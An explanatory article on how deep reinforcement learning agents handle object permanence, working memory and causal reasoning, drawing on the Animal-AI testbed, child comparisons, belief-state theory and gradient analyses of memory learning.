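# Causal reasoning, object permanence and working memory in deep reinforcement learning agents

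## What the three abilities are and how a reinforcement learning agent works

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose actions by trial and error, using a numerical reward to measure success. The network and the body or game character it controls together make up an agent. Such agents have surpassed people at Go and the video game Dota. Researchers have also given them much simpler tests, adapted from experiments on children, primates and chicks, to study three abilities: object permanence, working memory and causal reasoning.

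In one of these tests, the agent watches a reward fall behind one of three walls. A ramp leads over each wall. The agent can climb any of them, but it cannot get out again once it has dropped down on the far side, so it has only one choice. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to trained agents and to children aged four to seven in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The task tests object permanence because, after the reward has fallen, the three walls look alike and nothing in the agent's current image shows which ramp is the right one.

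### The three abilities

Object permanence means treating an object that is out of sight as still existing somewhere. *Object permanence in rooks (Corvus frugilegus)* (Cornero and Clayton, 2024) summarises the stages in which the psychologist Jean Piaget described its development in infants. At first, infants follow a moving object with their eyes but do not search for it once it disappears. Later they retrieve partly covered objects, then fully covered ones. Even then they make the "A-not-B error", in which they find an object several times in place A and keep searching there even after they have just watched it move to B.

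The age at which infants first show object permanence depends on how it is measured. Infants of three and a half months look longer at a drawbridge that seems to pass through the space where an object should have stopped it, yet nine-month-olds still often search for a hidden object in the wrong place, as *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* recounts. Measures can also disagree for artificial agents, because an agent's network may encode information that its behavior never reveals.

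Working memory is the ability to hold a small amount of information for a short time and change it as the task requires. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* estimates that people can hold about four chunks of information at once, and that an item lasts about 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal. The psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch, who recast short-term memory as working memory, emphasized the active manipulation of information.

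*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retention from rewriting in an agent's memory. Retention keeps a stored fact unchanged, while rewriting replaces it when it goes out of date. For example, pedestrians who have read "turn left at the park" must drop that instruction when they see a detour sign. In the three-wall scene, retention is enough unless somebody moves the reward to another wall in full view.

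Causal reasoning means predicting the effects of an action or an outside change, rather than which things usually occur together. Suppose a hidden timer runs half of the time, and whenever it runs it both lights a lamp and holds a door open. Someone who only watches will find the door open every time the lamp is lit, so P(open | lamp lit) = 1. But lighting the lamp by hand doesn't affect the door, which will still be open only half of the time, written P(open | do(lamp lit)) = 0.5.

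The "do" marks an intervention, which *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines as setting a variable from outside to override its natural causes. The timer is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together though neither causes the other, so lighting the lamp does not help an agent get through the door.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged such questions in three layers, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. Doing covers whether an aspirin will cure a headache. Imagining covers counterfactuals, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

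In all three abilities, the right action depends on something absent from the current image, such as which wall hides the reward, an earlier instruction, or the timer that controls both the lamp and the door. The abilities overlap but are distinct. An agent could pass the three-wall test by storing only "middle ramp", without any expectation about objects in general. It would have working memory but not object permanence, and a single test cannot distinguish the two.

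### Learning from reward

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation, usually an image, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward, which is usually zero. In Animal-AI, the simulated arena used for the three-wall task, the agent has nine actions. It earns reward by reaching green and yellow objects before time runs out, and it has to avoid red zones.

The policy is the rule by which the agent turns what it has observed into an action. In a deep reinforcement learning agent the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. Training aims to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for a little less:

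$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With the discount factor γ at 0.997, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 74% of its value. The network's weights start out random, so the agent's behaviour is more or less random too. Some attempts reach a reward by chance, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to it more probable. Nobody tells the agent which action was right or that there was something worth remembering.

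Two algorithms appear often in tests of these abilities. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. PPO alternates between gathering experience and updating the network. For each action taken, it estimates an "advantage", which is how much better or worse the outcome was than expected, and raises or lowers the action's probability accordingly.

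A clipping rule keeps each change small. With the usual setting of 20%, an update gains nothing further from raising an action's probability once it has gone from 0.30 to 0.36. Schulman and colleagues tested the rule on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the size of each change.

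Most implementations of PPO learn to estimate how valuable a state is, because they need that estimate to compute the advantage. Voudouris and colleagues describe PPO as working without any such calculation, which is true only of the basic idea. PPO does not learn a model of what will happen next.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer-v3, an agent that combines three networks. The world model uses past actions and encodings of past observations to predict future encodings and rewards. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and the actor, which is the policy, chooses the actions. The actor learns from imagined sequences of up to 16 steps, which the world model generates from remembered starting points, rather than directly from real experience. In the real environment, the actor picks each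 action without planning ahead.

Dreamer-v3 used a single configuration to outperform specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, and it collected diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduce its successor, Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They observe that earlier world models could not accurately predict how objects interact in complex environments, a weakness that matters in a test about objects.

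The two algorithms also differ in where memory comes from. PPO is a rule for updating a network, and the designer chooses whether that network carries information from one step to the next. Dreamer-v3 always carries a recurrent state, because its world model requires one to make predictions.

### Partial observability and the belief state

The standard mathematical description of a decision problem consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities P(s' | s, a), the chance that action a takes the world from state s to state s'. If the agent can see the state, it needs no memory, because the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

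A partially observable decision problem adds a set of observations and a function O(o | s', a), the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s'. The agent receives o, not s'. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998), give the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. They call reacting only to the latest observation "hardly a promising approach", because the robot would have to do the same thing in every place that looks the same.

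How much of its environment an agent can observe depends on the task. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes several versions of the game Battleship. In the hardest version, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. In an easier one, it sees a board with all its earlier hits and misses, which is the information a perfect memory would supply. In the easiest version, it sees where the ships are.

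A task is called memory-improvable if agents with more information about the environment's state score higher than agents with less, other things being roughly equal. Not every task with hidden variables meets this condition. In a popular set of simulated walking tasks, agents with a recurrent memory and only part of the information often beat memoryless agents that had all of it. Scores on those tasks evidently depend on something other than missing information, so a good score on a task with hidden variables is weak evidence of memory.

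What should an ideal agent carry forward? Kaelbling and colleagues answer with the belief state, written b, which gives a probability for every possible state of the world in the light of everything the agent has observed and done. A single best guess would not do, because an agent that is unsure may do better to look again than to act. The full set of probabilities is enough. Once the agent has it, no further record of the past would improve its decisions. After each action a and observation o, the new belief b' follows from the old one:

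$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The rightmost term, b(s), is the old probability of state s. Multiplying it by P(s' | s, a) and summing over all s gives the probability that the world is now in s', before the agent takes the new observation into account. The formula then multiplies this prediction by O(o | s', a), the probability of observing o if action a led to s'. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be divided by their total to make them sum to 1.

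In the three-wall scene, the state is the wall that hides the reward. Before the reward falls, each wall has a one-third probability of being the one that will hide it. The agent then glimpses the reward going down behind the middle wall. Suppose such glimpses are right 90% of the time and the errors are split evenly between the other two walls.

| Wall | Belief before | Chance of this glimpse if the reward is there | Product | Belief after |
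|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.333 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 0.90 |
| Right | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.05 |

Then the reward is out of sight and lies still. The transition term leaves every probability unchanged, because the reward stays behind the same wall. The observation term changes nothing either, since the agent sees three blank walls wherever the reward is. Exact retention therefore means that the belief should remain at 0.05, 0.90, 0.05, whether the agent waits for two steps or two hundred.

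An agent that reacts only to the present image has no such numbers to keep. Three identical walls give it one chance in three, however clearly it saw the fall. (It could cheat a little by turning to face the middle wall at once, so that its own posture stores the answer.)

The same formula covers rewriting. If someone moves the reward from its hiding place to the right-hand wall while the agent watches, the transition term moves the probability there too. If a second glimpse instead contradicted the first and pointed to the right-hand wall, the probabilities would be about 0.49 for the middle wall, 0.49 for the right and 0.03 for the left.

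An agent can learn about its position even from not seeing something. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four cells in which the agent recognises only the goal, in the third cell, and each move has a one in ten chance of going the wrong way. The agent starts with equal probabilities for the other three cells. After it tries to move east twice and doesn't see the goal either time, the probability that it is in the easternmost cell has risen from 0.33 to 0.74.

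### From the belief state to the memory state

Exact belief tracking soon becomes impossible. Ten objects that can each be in any of 100 places already allow 10²⁰ arrangements, and the agent would also need the true transition and observation probabilities, which it is not given. A network therefore uses a memory state instead, the internal numbers it carries from one step to the next. Shchendrigin and colleagues write the memory update in general form as a learned function of the old memory state, the latest action and the latest observation. They divide this function into a part that forgets, a part that encodes the new input and a part that combines the two.

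The belief update takes the same inputs in the same order as a recurrent network's memory update, as Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst point out in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022). They tested whether training makes the network's memory state carry more information about the belief. In one of their tasks, a T-maze, the agent sees a cue at the start, walks down a corridor 50 cells long, and must turn the way the cue indicated. Specifying the belief in this maze takes 6.67 bits of information. After training, the memory states of the best networks shared about 6.5 bits with the belief, and no network that shared less than 5 bits reached the maximum reward.

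When the researchers added variables that had no bearing on the reward, the memory state held less information about them as training went on. A network trained this way therefore approximates the part of the belief that is relevant to reward. The experiment is weaker evidence of how easily a network can learn this from reward alone, because the researchers had biased the agent's random exploration towards the far end of the corridor.

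The numbers in an ordinary network's memory state have no labels to show what they represent, so researchers need a tool to interpret them. Some designers build labels in. For example, *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) divides the memory state into an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, and the policy takes both as input.

The most common tool for testing what information a network holds is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a given fact, such as which of three walls hides the reward, from weighted sums of the network's internal numbers. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe identifies the right wall in new episodes well over a third of the time, the memory state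 contains that information, although the policy may not use it.

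## The Animal-AI tests and how agents and children score on them

Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) introduced Animal-AI, the arena used for the three-wall task, in *The Animal-AI Environment*. They built it to recreate experiments from animal psychology and planned to test a single trained agent on hundreds of them. Some experiments test object permanence, working memory or causal reasoning, while others only require the agent to fetch food in the open. Comparing scores across the set can therefore help to distinguish a missing ability from clumsy movement or poor vision.

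### The arena and the testbed

The arena is a fenced square, 40 units on a side, and the agent is a ball one unit wide. The agent sees a colour image from its own position and senses its speed. At each step it can push itself forwards, backwards or not at all, and turn left, right or not at all, which gives nine possible actions. Each turn covers six degrees, so turning to face the opposite way takes 30 steps. A physics engine simulates gravity, friction and collisions.

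The rewards stand in for food. Touching a green ball ends the episode, but the agent can keep collecting after touching a yellow one. Red balls and red zones end the episode with a loss. An agent loses one point by waiting out the full time limit, and orange zones drain reward ten times as fast. Experimenters build their apparatus from walls, ramps, tunnels and pushable blocks. They can force a single choice by starting the agent on a platform that it can leave but not climb back onto.

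Each test has a pass mark, the reward an agent needs to pass. The designers usually set this mark so that an agent passes if it collects the most food possible in the time allowed. In a maze with six arms and food at the end of each, for example, the agent has to collect all six pieces.

The Animal-AI testbed has 300 tasks, in ten levels of 30. Each task has three variants, making 900 tests. The variants differ in details such as where the agent starts or how large the food is.

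| Level | Name | What the agent faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food retrieval | Food in an open arena |
| 2 | Preferences | Choices between rewards, often in Y-shaped mazes |
| 3 | Static obstacles | Food behind walls or up ramps |
| 4 | Avoidance | Food among hazards |
| 5 | Spatial reasoning and support | Hidden food that the agent must locate by elimination, or food resting out of reach on another object |
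| 6 | Generalisation | Earlier tasks with new colours or shapes |
| 7 | Internal modelling | Earlier tasks in which the lights go out |
| 8 | Object permanence and working memory | Food that disappears behind objects |
| 9 | Numerosity and advanced preferences | Choices between different amounts of food |
| 10 | Causal reasoning | Food that the agent can obtain only by moving other objects |

"Lights out" on level 7 means the agent's image turns completely black. In one task, the agent has to steer around a patch of deadly red floor while the image goes black at intervals.

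Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) illustrate the harder levels in a later paper, also called *The Animal-AI Environment*. In a level 8 task, the agent first sees green food in the middle of a red zone. Then the lights go out and the food rolls behind a wall on the left, so remembering where it was is not enough to find it.

Level 10 includes a version of the trap-tube task, which psychologists have given to great apes. The agent can push either of two blocks towards the food, but only the right-hand one would knock the food into a red zone. An agent that had learned only to push blocks near food would choose the wrong one about half the time. In a string-pulling task on the same level, the food lies inside a red zone and only a U-shaped block can drag it out.

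### Why the organisers kept the tests secret

Psychologists often record only an animal's first attempt with a new apparatus. In *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) explain that with practice, the animal could learn a sequence of movements that happens to reach the food, and its success would then be weak evidence of the ability being tested. Reinforcement learning researchers, by contrast, have often trained an agent on many versions of a task and then tested it on more versions of that task.

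Training on tasks like those in the test can inflate an agent's score, as an experiment by Beyret and colleagues shows. They trained one PPO agent on randomly generated 2×2 mazes and another in arenas with a growing number of scattered walls but no mazes. The maze-trained agent solved 99% of new 2×2 mazes, compared with 64% for the other agent. Its lead was much smaller on 3×3 mazes (78% to 70%), scrambled mazes (55% to 53%) and circular mazes (41% to 39%), so most of its advantage was specific to 2×2 mazes.

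A shortcut is a rule that earns reward in training without the ability the task is supposed to test. For example, walls in the testbed are normally grey and ramps pink, so an agent could learn to steer around grey patches without learning anything about solid objects. It would do well with grey walls but fail if their colour changed, so testing it on more grey walls would not reveal the shortcut.

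Held-out tests, which use tasks the agent did not meet in training, guard against shortcuts of this kind, but an agent can fail one for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) warn in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that tests designed for humans can underestimate an AI system's ability as well as overestimate it. For example, an agent that no longer recognises food in a strange-coloured room will fail a memory test there, however good its memory is.

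### The 2019 competition

The testbed first served as the secret exam for the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 contest in which sixty teams worked on agents for four months. The teams received the arena and all of its objects and could build any training tasks they liked, but the organisers told them little about the tests. Teams submitted their agents to a private server, which returned only the number of tests passed.

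For comparison, the organisers hand-coded a heuristic agent that has no memory. It adds up the food colours and hazard colours in the left and right halves of its image, then steers towards the food and away from the hazards. Any test it passes can therefore be passed without memory or reasoning about hidden things.

Crosby and colleagues reported the results by 12 task categories rather than by the ten levels. The table gives the percentage of tests passed in seven of these categories. The last two columns cover only the entrants that beat the hand-coded agent overall.

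| Category | Hand-coded agent | Entrants' mean | Best entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Y-mazes | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Detours | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Internal models (lights out) | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |

The zero for object permanence is reassuring because it shows that an agent can't pass those tests just by approaching visible food. The best entrant must therefore have done something more to score 25.6%, though it may have had a habit of looking behind walls rather than a memory of where the food went. The lights-out tests are less demanding. An agent with no memory passed 28.9% of them, probably because it could correct its course each time the lights came back on.

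On the tests of support and gravity, the trained agents did worse on average than the hand-coded one. Crosby and colleagues found that many of the trained agents did not recognise food in the upper half of their image. Presumably their developers had trained them mostly with food on the ground, so the agents had learned to respond to food only where it usually appeared.

Most entrants used deep reinforcement learning. The winning agent, Trrrrr, used PPO with a recurrent memory. Its developer, Denys Makoviichuk, watched how it behaved on his own test tasks and adjusted its training and rewards accordingly. For example, he added a small reward for moving upwards so that it would seek out ramps.

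### Children and agents on the same tasks

Beyret and colleagues assumed that people would score close to 100% on the testbed. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) tested this assumption with children aged 6 to 10. The researchers picked four tasks at random from each level and turned these 40 tasks into an online game. Before starting, the children watched a two-minute video and could practise in tutorial rounds.

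The researchers excluded any child or agent that failed at least two of the four level 1 tasks. This removed 7 of the 59 children who had finished the game, leaving 52, and 24 of the 54 competition agents with complete results, leaving 30. Almost half of these agents therefore could not reliably fetch food in the open, and the comparison covers only the better ones.

The children's median score was 0.63 and the agents' was 0.35, where 1 represents the maximum possible points on a task. The two groups did about equally well on levels 1 and 2, but the children were significantly better on the other eight. No agent's average reached the pass mark on levels 3, 6, 8, 9 or 10, whereas at least some children's did. At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks. But the tasks were much harder for people than Beyret and colleagues had supposed, and even the children's mean score was below the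 average pass mark.

The same study looked for shortcuts by comparing tasks that differ only in ways that should not matter. One comparison paired a simple level 1 navigation task with a level 6 task in which the walls, floor and ceiling had odd colours. Agents scored significantly lower on the recoloured task (p < 0.0001). The reported rank statistic is 464 out of a possible 465, which means that practically every agent did worse.

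This result is slightly uncertain because, in their discussion, the researchers attribute the comparison to another task, an escape maze with coloured walls. If they did use the maze, its layout could explain some of the drop. At least one agent, Trrrrr, solved the recoloured navigation task about as well as the average child. The competition's runner-up, ironbar, did poorly on all four level 6 tasks.

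Another comparison used three Y-shaped mazes, one from level 3 with solid block walls and two from level 6 with walls that look like fences. In the first fence maze, the food is inside the Y and the agent is outside. In the second, their positions are swapped. The agents' scores on the block maze differed significantly from their scores on the second fence maze (p = 0.031) but not the first (p = 0.054). The researchers took this as a sign that the agents relied on shortcuts, because the two fence mazes differ only in the positions of the agent and food.

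The evidence for that reading is weak. The two p-values fall just either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, and the study reports no direct comparison of the two fence mazes. The rank statistics also imply that only six of the 30 agents scored differently on the block maze and either fence maze, while the other 24 had identical scores, most likely because they failed both. Trrrrr's results are more informative, because it solved the first fence maze and did very poorly on the second.

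### How the best two agents did on levels 7, 8 and 10

The agents Trrrrr and ironbar had nearly equal overall scores, around the 22nd percentile of the children, but succeeded at different tasks. On level 7, both outperformed the average child in two of the lights-out tasks. This may have little to do with remembering the scene, because the agents receive their speed as numbers, while children have to read it from the screen.

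On level 8, the average child did better than both agents in the two tasks that required choosing between several hiding places. In a third task, two pieces of food move behind walls and the player has to retrieve both. Both agents did poorly, although ironbar did no worse than the average child. In the fourth, food rolls out of a red zone and behind a wall. Ironbar succeeded, while Trrrrr and the average child failed.

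With four tasks, a single success or failure can depend on details of the layout. Recordings help explain some results. In one of the hiding tasks, the food had dropped into a hole, and Trrrrr circled on a large ramp instead of searching for it. Its developer had rewarded a preference for ramps in training, so this failure is as much evidence about the agent's priorities as about its memory.

Children and agents both did badly on level 10. The average child and both agents failed the two string-pulling tasks. Real string-pulling is much easier, and human infants can manage a horizontal version at about 42 weeks. The virtual version has no pulling action, so the player must either turn away from the food and push the handle or reverse into it. The hook is also too large to see all at once. Since babies can solve the physical task, ten-year-olds probably fail the virtual one because of the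 controls and the view. An agent's failure on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that it cannot reason about causes.

The other two level 10 tasks, in which the player pushes blocks to reach food, distinguish agents from children better, because the agents did worse than the average child on them. But an agent may fail these tasks because it has had too little practice at pushing things. The competition's tool-use results are consistent with this, since even the easiest tasks in that category involved handling objects.

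Comparisons between children and agents have further complications:

- The children had twice as long for each task, because adults in a pilot study could not finish several tasks within the agents' limits.
- They played at home without supervision, so a parent or sibling may have helped.
- They could learn during the test, while the agents could not.
- Their results fell into two loose groups associated with how often they played joystick games. No age group did significantly better than another.

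These points make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but they do not easily explain its pattern. Extra time and gaming experience should help on all levels, yet the two groups scored similarly on simple food retrieval and very differently when food was hidden or blocked.

### Training new agents on the testbed

The competition agents came from many developers, who trained them in different and largely undisclosed ways. For a 2025 journal article, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues therefore trained two standard algorithms themselves, Dreamer-v3 and PPO, for 25 million steps each and ran them on all 900 tests. They also tested a random agent and a new heuristic agent.

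This time, a third of the final tests were exact copies of training tasks and the rest were closely similar, whereas the competition agents had seen none of the tests before. The agents first trained on one variant of each level 1 task. Every two million steps, the researchers added one variant of each task from the next level, until the agents were practising on 300 tasks. They then trained on all 300 for another five million steps.

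The table compares the agents' odds of passing, which are the number of passes divided by the number of failures. On level 1, the random agent's estimated odds were about 1 to 21. The last column shows how many times higher or lower the other agents' odds were than the random agent's, allowing for differences between levels.

| Agent | Training steps | Practised on testbed tasks? | Place in the 2019 ranking | Odds relative to random agent |
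|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trrrrr | 70 million | No | 1st | 22.1 |
| ironbar | 20 million | No | 2nd | 21.9 |
| Dreamer-v3 | 25 million | Yes | 25th of 64 | 6.5 |
| Heuristic agent | None | No | 27th of 64 | 6.2 |
| Random agent | None | No | 60th of 64 | 1.0 |
| PPO | 25 million | Yes | 61st of 64 | 0.6 |
| Children | None | No | Not ranked | 47.2 |

The places given for the last four agents show where they would have finished in the competition. The children's figure comes from the 40 tasks of the earlier study.

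Dreamer-v3 beat the random agent on levels 1, 2, 6 and 7, but not on levels 8 or 10. It had trained on variants of those tasks, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the failure. Overall, it ranked only two places above an agent that has no memory and does not learn.

That comparison is slightly unfair to Dreamer-v3. The heuristic agent sends out 45 rays across the 60 degrees in front of it, and each ray returns the type and distance of the object it hits. Dreamer-v3 achieved a similar overall score, but it had to learn to recognise everything from a 64 by 64 pixel image.

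The heuristic agent was also competitive with the best agents on level 7, where the lights go out. This result, like the hand-coded agent's in 2019, means that a good score there is poor evidence of an internal model, despite the level's name.

The standard PPO agent did no better than random actions, but the algorithm alone doesn't explain this, since Trrrrr and ironbar were both customised versions of PPO. Ironbar came second after 20 million steps, fewer than the standard agent had. Its developer had designed a training programme for it and gave it a higher-resolution image, 84 pixels on a side. Beyret and colleagues had pointed out before these results existed that a score on the testbed depends on both the algorithm and its training tasks, so a difference between two scores can come from either.

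Two smaller experiments by Voudouris, Slater and colleagues help locate the problem. In one, a tree drops ten pieces of food and the agent has to collect them. After a million steps of training on this task alone, PPO performed well above chance, so it can learn to see and fetch food in the arena. In the other, the agent has to press a button that makes food appear nearby. Dreamer-v3 learned to do this after two million steps, and it did even better when training began with the agent right in front of the button. PPO did not score significantly above chance in either condition.

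The amount of training was small for such a varied set of tasks. If the steps were spread evenly over the tasks in each stage, a level 8 task received about 39,000 steps (roughly 80 episodes of 500 steps) and a level 10 task about 23,000 (roughly 47 episodes). By comparison, *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training Dreamer-v3 for 100 million steps on Memory Maze, a benchmark with a single kind of maze in several sizes. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues expected that more training and a better curriculum would raise the scores.

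### What a level 8 score can measure

Level 8 was hard for all the agents and the children. Across both groups, the odds of passing it were 0.30 times those of level 1, compared with 0.37 times for level 10 and 0.18 times for level 9, where the player must compare amounts of food. Level 6 was easier than level 1, with odds 1.77 times as high. This is surprising because the agents in the 2022 study did especially badly on level 6. The two analyses cover different agents, but the earlier one also used only four tasks per level, and its four from level 6 may have been unusually hard.

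An agent may score low on level 8 because it forgets where the food went, because it does not treat hidden food as still there, or because it cannot get around the wall, and the score alone does not distinguish these causes. An agent can also pass without tracking the food, since in a task with a single hiding place, an agent that searches behind every wall will find it.

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) addresses this problem by estimating several abilities at once from results on many tasks with different demands. The researchers tried the method on simulated agents in test cases built around O-PIAAGETS, a larger set of object permanence tests for the same arena. Some agents had object permanence but a serious weakness elsewhere, such as in navigation. Others, which the researchers called "fraudsters", behaved as if they had object permanence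 but followed some other rule. The total number of passes did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of agent, so later tests pair each hiding task with control tasks that make the same demands on movement and vision but leave the food in view.

The 2025 results appear to be the latest for deep reinforcement learning agents on the full testbed. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), which tested language models in the same arena, still used the top ten competition entrants to represent the best held-out performance of deep reinforcement learning. Agents have improved since. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4, the successor to Dreamer-v3, accurately simulates many object interactions in Minecraft, so Dreamer-v3's 25th place is a poor guide to how Dreamer 4 would perform.

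A new run would also need new tests, because Crosby and colleagues made all 900 public after the competition, so anyone can train on them. They announced that they would add a new hidden set.

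## Why reward alone is a weak teacher of memory

Training on reward alone may be one cause of low scores on hidden-food tasks. A reward shows how well an episode went, but not why. An agent that turns the wrong way at a junction loses a point whether it never looked at the signpost, forgot it, or remembered it and turned the wrong way anyway.

The T-maze reduces this problem to a single bit. The agent sees a left or right cue, walks down a corridor that looks the same whichever cue it saw, and earns +1 if its turn at the junction matches the cue and −1 if it doesn't. Tao and colleagues trace the task to Bakker's 2001 test of long-term recall. Shchendrigin and colleagues use the same two rewards but subtract 0.01 whenever the agent fails to move towards the junction, which should help it get there.

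Suppose the corridor is 50 steps long and the agent has a recurrent network. At the first step, the network combines the cue with its memory state, and its weights determine whether a left cue leaves a different trace from a right one. At each later step, it computes a new memory state from the old one, so the trace survives only if every update preserves it. At the junction, the policy converts the memory state into probabilities of turning left and right.

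Once the reward arrives, the training algorithm makes the chosen turn more or less probable. To do this, it calculates how a small change in each weight would have changed the probability of that turn. This calculation, called backpropagation through time, runs backwards from the junction, through every memory update, to the step where the agent saw the cue.

### Why storing and using depend on each other

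Two numbers can describe how much the agent has learned. Let r measure storage, so that a bit in the memory state matches the cue with probability (1 + r)/2 when the agent reaches the junction. The bit matches only by chance at r = 0 and always matches at r = 1. Let k measure use, so that the turn follows the stored bit with probability (1 + k)/2. The turn is unrelated to the bit at k = 0 and always follows it at k = 1.

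| Stored bit | Turn | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the cue | Follows the bit | (1 + r)(1 + k)/4 | +1 |
| Matches the cue | Goes against the bit | (1 + r)(1 − k)/4 | −1 |
| Differs from the cue | Follows the bit | (1 − r)(1 + k)/4 | −1 |
| Differs from the cue | Goes against the bit | (1 − r)(1 − k)/4 | +1 |

Multiplying each reward by its probability and adding up the four rows gives the expected reward J, and most of the terms cancel:

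$$J = rk, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial r} = k, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial k} = r$$

The two derivatives, or gradients, are the rates at which expected reward rises as storage or use improves. The rate for storage is proportional to k, and the rate for use is proportional to r. An untrained agent with r = k = 0 therefore gains nothing from a small improvement in either one alone. Even if it stored the cue perfectly, it would still average zero reward, because its turns would not depend on the stored bit.

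This starting point is not a permanent trap. Random initial weights usually leave some faint trace of the cue and some faint tendency to act on it. If r and k both start at 0.01 and follow their exact gradients, they grow exponentially. They then take between four and five times as long to reach 1 as storage alone would take in an agent that already used the bit perfectly. For the first half of that time the expected reward stays below 0.01, so the learning curve looks flat. (Negative values work too. An agent that stores the wrong direction and always turns against it is always right.)

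Real training algorithms must estimate the gradients from episodes. In the simplest method, when k is zero, each episode gives an estimate of either +1 or −1 for the gradient of k, and these estimates average out to r over many episodes. If r is 0.01, it takes about 10,000 episodes for the random error in that average to fall to the size of the gradient. Dreamer-v3 and PPO had roughly 80 episodes on each level 8 task in the Animal-AI experiment, although practice on one task could help with others.

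The model leaves out almost everything about a real network, and Lambrechts and colleagues found that recurrent agents do learn T-mazes. But *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) gives direct evidence that a network able to hold a fact may still not learn to hold it from reward. Allchin trained agents on small machines whose state is hidden. In the machine called parity, a 0 or a 1 appears at each step, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent chooses the symbol about half the time, and otherwise it is picked at random. The agent sees every symbol, but its only reward is 1 point at the end if the number of 1s is even.

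A recurrent network that Allchin trained on the correct answers tracked the state perfectly, even in sequences four times as long as those in training. When trained with a basic reward-driven algorithm, the same kind of network did no better on parity than random play, and a linear probe could not recover the state from its activations. Five times as much training made no difference. PPO scored about 80% of the best possible result, compared with 67% for random play.

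Allchin then generated 153 new machines. In 103 of them, no symbol merges two states, so the agent has to keep a running count, as it does for parity. The PPO agents failed to learn the state in 86 of these 103 machines and in 20 of the other 50, even though supervised networks could represent it. A possible reason is that one later random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, so an early action has no effect on the average reward unless the agent's later actions depend on the count. This is the same mutual dependence as between r and k. Allchin's mathematical bound on the effect assumes that later actions ignore what happened earlier, so it describes the starting point of learning and does not determine whether learning is possible.

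### How the learning signal weakens on the way back

Distance makes the problem worse. Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026), in *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, write the total effect of a network's weights on its memory state at step t as a sum over all earlier steps:

$$S_t = D_t + B_t D_{t-1} + B_t B_{t-1} D_{t-2} + \dots + B_t B_{t-1} \cdots B_2 D_1$$

Here D_j is the direct effect of the weights on the memory state at step j, such as how they stored the cue. Each B_i measures how much the memory state at step i changes when the previous state changes slightly. The effect that storing the cue has on the final turn therefore includes a factor B_i for every step in between.

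If every factor is 0.9, about 0.5% of the signal is left after 50 steps (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). This loss compounds with the one from the T-maze model, so with k at 0.1, the gradient for storage falls from 0.1 to about 0.0005. A factor of 0.99 leaves 61% after 50 steps but only 8% after 250. Factors above 1 can make training unstable, since a factor of 1.1 multiplies the signal by 117 over 50 steps.

A memory can preserve its contents without preserving the signal needed to train it. The 2023 paper *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* describes a memory with two stable states, like a light switch. Such a memory can hold a bit indefinitely because it returns to the nearest stable state after a small disturbance. For the same reason, a slightly better or worse way of storing the cue usually leads to the same final state. The gradient therefore shrinks towards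 zero, giving the training algorithm little information about how to improve what the memory stores.

Most training programs also deliberately send the learning signal back only a fixed number of steps. Backpropagation through time needs a record of every step it passes through, so the computing resources it uses grow with the delay, as *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes. If the limit is 20 steps and the agent saw the cue 50 steps ago, the gradient for storing the cue is exactly zero, so reward can't improve how the agent stores it. The gradient for using the cue remains, so the agent can still learn to act on any trace of it that happens to be in memory.

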